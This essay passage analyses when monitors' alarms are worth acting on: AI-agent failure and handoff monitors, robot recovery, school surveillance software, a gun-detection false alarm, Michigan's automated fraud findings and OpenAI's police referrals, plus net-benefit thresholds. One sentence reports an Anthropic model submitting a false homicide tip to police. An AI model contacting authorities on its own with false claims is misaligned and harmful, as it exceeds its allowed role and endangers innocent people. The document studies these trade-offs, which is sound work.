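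The researchers then trained two monitors with the same inputs, type of model and method of setting thresholds. The one that learned to predict failure had an average regret of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the one that learned to predict the score after a handoff.

A large part of the gap came from runs that looked very likely to fail. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing off was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Making the probabilities more realistic couldn't separate the cases to hand off from the cases to quit, because it changed the scores without changing their order. In a related test, the researchers cut the average error in an agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed the same.

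The gain depended on how useful the available response was. The next table compares complete systems, which differ in other ways besides what they learned to predict.

| Benchmark | Response available | Regret when acting on predicted failure | Regret when acting on predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (chores) | Expert finishes the task | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Expert takes the next three steps | 0.245 | 0.169 |
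| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Agent rechecks its answer | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotPotQA | Agent rechecks its answer | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The gain on GSM8K was small, and the gain on HotPotQA could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the recheck with the correct answer, the gain on GSM8K grew from 0.03 to 0.13, which suggests that rechecking was too weak a response for better timing to matter much. The gain on HotPotQA hardly changed.

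The expert in the ALFWorld test was a planning program built into the simulator, so it was unusually reliable. When the researchers stopped the expert after two or three steps, predicting the value of a handoff no longer beat predicting failure. To beat it, the monitor also had to predict the value of letting the agent continue.

Acting on predicted value still worked better than acting on predicted failure in a more realistic test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where GPT-5.4 took over after a handoff. The monitor that acted on predicted failure handed off 48% of tasks, with a success rate of 37%. The one that acted on predicted value handed off 35%, with a success rate of 45%. Handing off every task gave a success rate of 40%.

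The scoring treats a failure as exactly as bad as a success is good, which is an arbitrary choice. Under that scoring, the monitor that acted on predicted failure did worse than quitting every task at the start. If failures carried no penalty, both monitors would do better than quitting at the start, and the one that acted on predicted value would still be ahead, by 0.29 to 0.21. The test doesn't show how much of its lead came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better times.

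### How many false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same replay method to simulated robot arms. Two AI models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms using camera images and written instructions. The researchers saved the state of each attempt at regular intervals, then restored the saved states and tried different responses, producing 128,340 replays from 1,562 attempts.

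From each saved state, the robot either carried on or followed a fixed recovery script, which paused the arm, released the object if necessary and backed away. In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, 66 attempts failed. In 14 of them, carrying on from at least one saved state had a reasonable chance of success, while following the script did in 33. But when the researchers added errors to the robot's movements, the script did worse than carrying on. With the smaller errors, carrying on could have rescued 50 of 51 failed attempts, and the script could have rescued 43.

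The researchers also worked out when it pays to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have spent failing. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt, minus the time left in the interrupted one. The two balance when the share of successful attempts that get a false alarm is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s\,c\,(T_{\text{fail}} - t_{\text{fail}})}{1 + C - c\,(T_{\text{ok}} - t_{\text{ok}})}$$

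Here $p$ is the failure rate, $s$ is the share of failures the monitor catches, and $c$ is the cost of each step, where a reset costs 1. $T_{\text{fail}}$ is the full length of a failed attempt, and $t_{\text{fail}}$ is when the alarm stops it. $T_{\text{ok}}$ and $t_{\text{ok}}$ are the corresponding times for attempts that would have succeeded but get a false alarm. $C$ is the average cost of completing a task without a monitor.

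One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for some time. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would stop 121 of them, saving time worth about 11 resets. Each false alarm wastes time worth about 1.24 resets, so the monitor would break even if it interrupted about 9 (1.01%) of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded. At its measured rate of 7.25%, it would interrupt 63 of them and waste time worth about 78 resets.

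Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set the monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms, but it gave more than that on new data. Even 5% would have been far too many. A guarantee that limits false interventions is of little use if the limit is above the break-even rate. Even for a detector that spotted every failure at the first step, that rate would be only about 3% of successful attempts with this robot, and about 2% with π0.5.

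These figures assume that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful attempts. Using the monitor was still worse than not using it when the researchers made a reset only twice as long as an attempt. But they also assumed that a failure wastes time and does no damage, which is reasonable for a simulated robot but often wrong for a real one. If every failure that the monitor didn't stop also caused damage equivalent to one reset, the highest false alarm rate at which a monitor is worth using would rise to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using, provided its alarms came before the damage.

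Conventional measures made the monitors look much better than they were. The researchers evaluated several monitors in different settings, for a total of 15 combinations, and applied five measures of detection and timing to each. Of the 75 resulting verdicts, 61 favored the monitors, though the verdicts overlap and so aren't independent tests. But in all 15 combinations, acting on the alarms was no better overall than never intervening.

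Every failure in the study was an attempt that ran out of time at step 220, so a score that counted how long each attempt lasted could separate failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. That score is useless as a warning because an attempt's length is known only at the end. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the monitor that detected a lack of movement fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

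Intervening did help in some cases where failures were common. The researchers tested another monitor, which read the control model's internal activity, on weakened robots that failed at least a third of the time. In three of six evaluations, using this monitor led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was only 0.04 resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. The count of none in 15 used a stricter statistical test that accounted for similarities between related tasks, which may explain why no reduction shows up there.

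### Gentler interventions and stronger critics

In all three experiments, a monitor could predict failure well and still make poor decisions, because the right decision also depends on what the response would achieve and what it would interrupt. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) calculate the effect of an alarm on a hypothetical agent that fails half its runs. The alarm catches 90% of the failures, wrongly flags 10% of the successes, and restarts the task each time it goes off. It lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if the new attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

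The experiments used simulations and benchmarks, mostly with simple interventions. Vasudev and colleagues also used a small critic. Better interventions or critics might have produced better results, and research on agents that fix software bugs gives some idea of how much better.

Starting again usually doesn't help. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Early in a run, their monitors could distinguish hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, but couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, where the AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Abandoning an attempt therefore meant using the rest of the budget on another try at the same hard task. Leaving runs alone gave a higher success rate at lower cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold they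 tested.

Restarting an interrupted agent can work better if the new attempt has access to the abandoned work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent when their monitor predicted failure, and let the new attempt see the old one's code changes and use them if they seemed helpful. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

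The difference came partly from less disruption. When the monitor wrongly interrupted a run, the agent went on to fail 27.5% of the time if it restarted from scratch, compared with 8.8% if it could reuse its work. However, the system used 44% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Wang and colleagues also gave each new attempt a fresh budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made new attempts share the original one, which helps explain why their conclusions differ.

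Advice can be disruptive too. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model comment on agents' work while they worked, an agent that solved 48% of tasks alone improved by 4.2 points, but one that solved 67% got worse by 3.2 points. This fits the break-even rule if recovery and disruption rates were similar for both agents, because the better agent had more successes to lose.

More capable critics don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to read records of finished runs and mark the first mistake, if there was one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the runs in a different format, marked none in the successful runs. But when the researchers checked 12 of the mistakes it marked in failed runs, the agent's chance of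 success hadn't dropped at 9 of them.

Shen and colleagues found better steps to restart from by resuming each failed run at many steps and measuring how often the agent then succeeded. They estimated that restarting from the best of these steps would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting where the OpenAI models had marked a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. They assumed that nobody would restart a run that would have succeeded. Finding the best steps took an average of 331 extra runs per failure, far too many for a monitor that has to decide while the agent is still working.

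## AI systems that report people to schools, agencies and police

Wrongly interrupting a software agent usually just makes a task fail, but a person whom a monitor wrongly reports may have to face a principal, a fraud investigator or an armed police officer. The trade-off is also harsher than in medicine, where a patient who has an unnecessary biopsy at least had some chance of benefiting from it. Stopping attackers benefits other people, so a person whom a monitor wrongly accuses of planning an attack had no chance of benefiting from the report. Alerts about suicide are an exception, since they are meant to help the person who triggers them.

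### Software that reads students' writing

According to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), about 1,500 American school districts use software from a company called Gaggle to search students' emails and online accounts for signs of trouble, including words such as "suicide" and "gun". The software also scans students' pictures and attachments.

Vendors rarely publish how often their alerts are false, so the best figures come from districts that keep their own records. The Associated Press obtained such records from Lawrence, Kansas, and Fortune (2025) published the analysis. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Students in one photography class had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle seemed to have detected nudity.

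If a third of the alerts were useful, Gaggle did better than the sepsis model, whose alerts were correct 14.5% of the time. But the officials themselves judged which alerts were useful, and the figures don't include students in trouble who set off no alert.

Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four students, perhaps because they write more fiction. One student there had to explain a short story with a mildly violent scene.

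Keyword filters may be worse than Gaggle. The Lawrence school district's older filter, which only matched keywords, produced 546,572 detections after Gaggle's launch, most of them false, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. But Gaggle also sent staff so many alerts that a district leader apologized to them.

School officials in Vancouver argued that even a false alarm can be worthwhile, and one counselor liked having a reason to meet a student she might not otherwise have met. That is a fair point if the alarm leads to a friendly conversation, but not if it leads to a search or a disciplinary record. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, cites cases in which monitoring exposed private details about students' sexuality. It also cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research supports the industry's claim to have saved thousands of lives.

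Students in Lawrence sued the school district, calling the monitoring a dragnet search of people not suspected of anything. Lawrence has since dropped Gaggle, but Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reports that the district now uses another company's software for the same purpose.

### The canceled gun alert in Baltimore County

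One evening in October 2025, a 16-year-old finished a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Banner. They found only the bag. Omnilert, an AI system that checks the school district's camera footage for guns, had mistaken it for a weapon.

Human reviewers had already caught the mistake. Particle News gives the timeline from district records:

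| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | District safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

Under the district's procedure, according to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, safety staff review every alert. They call the police if they validate it, and nothing more should happen if they cancel it.

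That works only if every report to the police goes through the safety staff. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, the principal also knew about the alert but not its cancellation, and she reported it 11 minutes after the reviewers had dismissed it. Faster or more accurate reviewers would have made no difference, because somebody still needed to tell the principal that the alert had been cancelled.

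It isn't clear how much the officers knew. ABC17 News reported that police described the call as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds as though somebody had seen a gun. But WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* says they were responding to the AI system's alert. The student said that about eight police cars came and that he wondered whether he was about to die.

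Omnilert and the district both said the system had worked as designed. They have a point, because it is meant to flag anything that looks like a gun and leave the decision to people. But the district runs it on more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alert every ten years, the district would get about 700 a year, or two a day. If reviewers wrongly validated 1% of those, they would send police after about seven unarmed people a year.

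The district responded with annual retraining and clearer instructions for alerts after school hours. This should help, though it relies on people remembering the right step in a frightening moment. Sending every cancellation automatically to everyone who received the alert would be safer.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) determined whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made fraud findings with no human backup, on cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

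MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people.

A monitor that is usually wrong can still be useful if its alarms lead to a second test, but Michigan treated the alarms as final decisions.

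The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings that staff had helped make. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter.

Suppose a woman honestly claims unemployment benefits for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then finds a job and earns $7,000 in the other seven. Her pay averages $538 a week over the whole quarter, so she appears to have committed fraud by claiming benefits while she was working.

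The 47.5% probably overstates how many of these people were innocent. The agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some reversals only mean that the agency couldn't prove fraud. Still, human involvement was clearly a weak safeguard, because an employee who checks a finding with the same faulty calculation will repeat the error.

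The state auditor found that the agency had not given the accused proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17 (2016) reported that some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

In August 2017, two years after the automatic findings stopped, the state announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017), but the refunds couldn't make up for the years people had gone without the money.

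### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Those cases are about systems that reported too much. The most prominent recent complaint about a chatbot company is that it reported too little.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, according to DW. The public soon learned that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

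OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen employees read the conversations, which described gun violence, and that some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

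At the time, OpenAI's rule was to contact the police about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Edelson, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning in the account.

That judgment may have been correct under a rule that requires imminent danger, because the attack came eight months later. Such a rule is likely to miss people who become dangerous slowly.

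OpenAI has since loosened the rule, although its wording has hardly changed. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and that OpenAI would refer the same account today. O'Leary also wrote that the company had begun revising its criteria several months earlier, so at least some of that work probably came before the shooting.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Software flags conversations, and trained staff read them in context and escalate the most serious for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal a ban, but the company describes no way to appeal a referral to the police.

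### What is known about the referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it didn't say how many led to arrests or turned out to be mistakes. It also gave no figure for earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser rule increased referrals. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates for referrals.

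The results of individual referrals have varied widely. One that seems to have worked involved a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would shoot his ex-girlfriend if she rejected him. He had bought three guns and was already harassing her, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking.

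A Brazilian case is harder to judge. OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI after nearly two months of messages about killing people, and the FBI alerted Brazil. Police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by June 20 and arrested him on June 19. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). A police official said everything OpenAI had reported proved true.

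The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was just talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and, as of September, prosecutors had not charged him. The referral may have saved the child's life, or it may have led to the detention of a man who would never have hurt him. Nobody can now find out which, because the authorities intervened before anything happened.

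OpenAI cited the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals help. But the arrest came in June, so the case was not among the 200 or more referrals OpenAI counted for July to September.

After an alert from the FBI, French police raided the Strasbourg home of a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. They found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case, but the man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, was hospitalized against his will, Particle News reported. It did not say whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI.

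### How a looser rule changes the numbers

Very few of a chatbot's users are planning an attack, so even a tiny error rate can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot over three months and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The software correctly flags 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 5,000 people. Staff then decide which of the flagged people to report.

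| Review rule | Attackers reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: staff report 90% of flagged attackers and 2% of the others | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Flexible: staff report 99% of flagged attackers and 10% of the others | 89 | 500 | 15% |

Under the flexible rule, the AI system reports eight more attackers and 400 more people who were planning nothing, which is 50 wrong reports for each extra attacker. By Pauker and Kassirer's rule, the flexible rule is worth adopting only if reporting an attacker does at least 50 times as much good as a wrong report does harm.

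The flexible rule would easily pass if reports usually stopped attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge and a wrong report led only to an awkward conversation at the front door. It might fail if most people planning violence would never have gone through with it, or if a wrong report often led to weeks in custody. The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the ones needed to replace them.

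### Comparing the four systems

| | Gaggle | Omnilert | MiDAS | ChatGPT referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Distress is fairly common, planned violence rare | Very low | Unknown | Very low |
| Known error rate | Almost two-thirds of alerts in Lawrence | None published | 93% of reviewed automatic findings | None published |
| Who checks | School staff | District safety staff | Nobody, for automatic findings | OpenAI staff, then police |
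| Time available to check | Depends on the threat | Minutes | Months or years | Hours to months |
| Harm that nobody can reverse | Lost privacy | Injury or death if police shoot | Years without the money | Time in custody |

In all four cases, the person reported bears most of the harm from a false alarm and has no say in where the threshold is set. Michigan eventually made up for some of that harm by paying refunds, but only after people had gone without the money.

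The lack of a human check was hardest to justify for MiDAS. A gun alert may leave only minutes to decide, but the state had time to have someone examine every MiDAS finding before it fined anybody. The delay would have harmed almost no one, because a benefit claim from 2007 can wait another month.

Police would also have had more time to respond in the Tumbler Ridge case than they do after a gun alert. Eight months would have been enough to make inquiries without sending armed officers to the door, though nobody can know whether inquiries would have prevented the attack.

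Human review wasn't enough in any of these places. In Baltimore County, the reviewers were right, but the principal didn't hear from them. In Michigan, staff relied on the same faulty wage calculation. At OpenAI, reviewers who saw a serious danger could not persuade the company's leaders. An AI system that can contact the police by itself may have no check. In October 2026, Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip through their website, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026).

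### Should companies report more people?

Canadian politicians think OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he was deeply disturbed that it didn't, according to Global News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. The best argument for reporting is that a company sees only what a user types, whereas police can find out whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. If police use a referral as a reason to make inquiries, even a fairly weak suspicion can be worth passing on.

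OpenAI also faces this argument in court. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing the company for failing to warn the police. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counts 30 new suits over the shooting. The company's inaction was harder to defend because its own monitoring had raised an alarm, as with the radiologists whom jurors blamed for overruling an AI.

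Lawsuits like these push companies to report more people, whether or not the extra reports are any good. The police could then receive so many weak referrals that they can't find the strong ones, as in Takáts's "crying wolf" model of bank reports.

People who want less reporting worry about what happens to those reported. OpenAI raised this concern after the shooting, saying that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. People with violent or suicidal thoughts may also stop talking about them. Journalism students in Lawrence similarly argued that monitoring could discourage critical journalism, and persuaded their district to exempt their files from Gaggle.

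The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies can show whether a user was answering a leading question, writing a story or raising the subject himself. Sending the whole conversation would help police dismiss a false alarm sooner, but it would also expose more of the user's private life.

Much of the disagreement is about how police respond to a referral. A weak suspicion could justify a phone call but not a raid, and a company that reports someone has little control over which one follows.

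Companies can also respond without involving the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). It is also giving ChatGPT the ability to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. These responses do less harm than a police report when the alarm is false, so they make sense at a lower threshold. But telling a family isn't always safe, because relatives may be the targets. The first people killed in Tumbler Ridge were the attacker's mother and stepbrother.

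## Putting the harm of acting into objectives and thresholds

Whether OpenAI should report more of its users to the police depends on how the benefit of reporting one more attacker compares with the harm of a wrong report. The designers of any monitor need to decide how many false alarms one correct alarm is worth, but few state their number. Medical researchers have a simple way to include this number when they score a monitor.

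### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a score called net benefit. It takes the correct alarms per person monitored and subtracts the false alarms per person, with each false alarm weighted by its harm:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people monitored and $t$ is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, so $t/(1-t)$ is the harm of a needless action divided by the benefit of a needed one. With a threshold of 10%, the harm of nine false alarms equals the benefit of one correct alarm.

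The monitor in the running example raises 475 correct alarms and 4,975 false ones among 100,000 people.

| Threshold | False alarms that cancel one correct alarm | Net benefit | Equivalent per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | +0.0042 | 425 correct alarms and no false ones |
| 8.7% | 10.5 | 0 | No monitor |
| 10% | 9 | −0.0008 | 78 correct alarms worse than no monitor |

The same monitor is well worth having at a threshold of 1% but worse than having no monitor at 10%. It breaks even at 8.7%, which is its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains that acting on a monitor's alarms is better than doing nothing exactly when its positive predictive value exceeds the threshold.

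Hoessly also shows that to beat a policy of acting on everyone, the share of unflagged people who have the problem must be below the threshold. In the example, 25 of the 94,550 unflagged people have the problem, or 0.026%. The monitor therefore beats both acting on everyone and acting on no one at any threshold between 0.026% and 8.7%. This means it is useful if helping one real case is worth between about 10 and 3,800 needless interventions.

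Ordinary accuracy measures can miss problems that net benefit picks up. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a cancer model's risk estimates by ten. The AUC stays the same because the patients' order doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably turn down a biopsy. Estimates that are too high instead flag people whose real risk is below the threshold. Hoessly points out that developers can often fix either problem by correcting the probabilities, without building a new model.

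### Who should choose the threshold?

Vickers and colleagues treat the threshold as a doctor's preference for a particular patient, often formed after talking with the patient. Their example is a prostate biopsy for men with a raised PSA, a blood marker. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. A father of young children might want a lower threshold than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures.

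People don't have to agree on one risk threshold if the same policy is best across the whole reasonable range. Vickers and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to demand more than a 20% risk before accepting a prostate biopsy. In their hypothetical study, using a prediction model beat the alternatives at every threshold from about 3% to 20%. Biopsying every man with a raised PSA was better only at lower thresholds.

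Evidence should constrain these preferences. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. It does more good than harm only for people whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to real harms and benefits. A company could make a poor monitor look useful by assuming a low enough threshold.

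An AI monitor usually has one setting for everyone, so it can't follow each person's preference. For a medical monitor, the obvious solution is for doctors and patients to agree on a range and for the hospital to choose a setting within it. Systems that report people are harder to set because the people harmed by false alarms usually have no say in the threshold. A body that answers to the people who could be reported, such as an elected school board, should therefore set the ratio and make it public.

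### Counting outcomes instead of diagnoses

Net benefit doesn't fix overdiagnosis by itself. Like the other accuracy measures, it normally counts finding a harmless tumor as a success.

Vickers and colleagues avoid this in their example by counting only high-grade prostate cancers, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A biopsy that finds a low-grade cancer counts as unnecessary. The same change can reverse the conclusion about whether the monitor in the running example is worth using. Suppose that a quarter of the 475 people it correctly flags, or about 119, would never have had symptoms. At a threshold of 8%, counting them as false alarms lowers the net benefit from 42 correct alarms per 100,000 people to −87.

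An overdiagnosis should count for more than a false alarm, because many people with a false alarm need only another test, whereas an overdiagnosed person may have surgery. It is also hard to tell who has been overdiagnosed. Tumor grade is a useful guide in prostate cancer, but many conditions have nothing comparable, and for those a developer can only estimate the number of overdiagnosed people from long comparisons between groups.

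### A fuller objective

Net benefit puts all the harm of a false alarm into one weight. That is convenient, but it hides where the harm comes from and so which change would reduce it. A fuller objective separates the sources:

$$\text{total harm} = m\,U + d\,A + f\,A + m\,O$$

$U$ is the number of people with the problem whom the tests miss, and $m$ is the average harm of a miss. $A$ is the number of interventions, $d$ is the direct harm of each one, and $f$ is the average harm from what follows it, such as further tests and operations. $O$ is the number of people whose problem the monitor catches but whom staff have no time to help. Overdiagnosis lowers $m$, because missing a harmless case does no damage.

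To see how each term changes the best policy, suppose early treatment spares one in ten people with the condition from serious harm, so $m$ is 0.1. Treatment directly injures one person in 1,000, and follow-on care injures another four. The second test is harmless and still has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A stricter version of the monitor has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it raises 1,395 alarms instead of 5,450. Staff can deal with only 2,000 people and take them in no particular order.

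The table gives the number of people seriously harmed, with each column adding a term to the ones before it.

| Policy | Missed problems only | Plus direct harm | Plus follow-on harm | Plus limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 100 | 500 | 59 |
| Treat after any alarm | 3 | 8 | 30 | 43 |
| Any alarm, then second test | 7 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
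| Stricter alarm, then second test | 14 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

A designer who counts only missed problems would treat all 100,000 people. One who also counts direct harm would treat only those with an alarm. If the designer counts follow-on harm too, the second test becomes worthwhile, even though it wrongly clears some people who are ill. The stricter alarm is better once limited attention is included, because staff who face 5,450 alarms never get to most of the real cases.

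The attention problem is partly fixable. The lower threshold would do much less damage if the monitor ranked its alarms and staff started with the most likely cases. A count of alarms can therefore mislead, since 5,450 ranked alarms may be easier to use than 2,000 unranked ones.

Developers can use this objective to choose a threshold or to train the model. Zhang and colleagues did something close to training on this objective when they taught a monitor to predict how much a handoff would help an AI agent.

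### More choices than alarm or silence

The policies in the table mostly offer two options, treating a person or leaving them alone. Adding gentler responses often improves the result more than moving the threshold does.

Suppose an alarm flags 100 people, 9 of whom have the condition. Treating a real case does 10 units of good, and treating anyone else does 1 unit of harm. Treating everyone scores 90 − 91 = −1, slightly worse than doing nothing. Suppose also that a recheck the next day would clear 80% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, and that the delay would reduce the benefit of treatment by 5%. Waiting, then treating only those still flagged, scores 85.5 − 18.2, or about +67. This would be better than doing nothing unless the delay reduced the benefit by about 80% or more. A day's delay could plausibly cause that much loss in sepsis, but hardly ever in a slow-growing cancer.

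Another test that carries little risk can replace waiting. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals* used net benefit to evaluate phi, a further blood test, for deciding which men with suspected prostate cancer should have imaging. Nobody knows exactly where the harms and benefits of a biopsy balance, so the study calculated results over a range of thresholds.

Asking the person does even less harm, but AI systems don't reliably do it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested agents on requests that didn't make clear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. It cites earlier research suggesting that models learn to fill in missing details and need examples of clarifying conversations to learn to ask instead.

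An agent can also take a reversible step first. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. A monitor could use these labels to let an agent keep reading files while it waits for approval to delete any. But the labels are only advisory, so a careful developer would also block dangerous calls from outside the model. POLAR does this for calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

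*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of responses for image classifiers whose inputs change over time, for example when images start coming from a different hospital. The controller could do nothing, correct the model's confidence (cost 0.2), hand cases to a person (0.3), adapt the model (1), return to an earlier version (1.5) or retrain it (12). It could also request correct labels, at a cost of 0.05 each, to check how the model was doing. After a rollback or retraining, it had to wait before repeating that action.

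These are the results on tissue images from several hospitals:

| Policy | Total cost | Time steps above the error limit | Time steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms but do nothing | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt the model constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Choose among the responses | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Choose among them, with a safety check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Choosing among responses cost less than half as much as constant adaptation, and with the safety check it was also safer. The alarm-only policy is a weak comparison because nobody responded to its alarms. The researchers also measured costs in their own units for things like computing and labeling. Handing a case to a person is one of the lowest-cost options, which may be unrealistic if the reviewers are already overloaded.

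### Active surveillance

Some of the best evidence for waiting comes from prostate cancer. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor a low-risk cancer with repeated tests and treat it only if it seems to be getting worse. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with localized prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or a form of monitoring. Hamdy and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2023 that, after 15 years, 3.1% of the monitored men had died of prostate cancer, compared with 2.2% after surgery and 2.9% after radiotherapy. These differences could easily be due to chance.

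The cancer spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, about twice the rate in the other groups, and about 60% of all the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. But they put off or avoided the incontinence and sexual problems that these treatments often cause. Some men would accept a higher risk of spread to delay or avoid these problems and others wouldn't, which is another reason to involve the patient in choosing the threshold.

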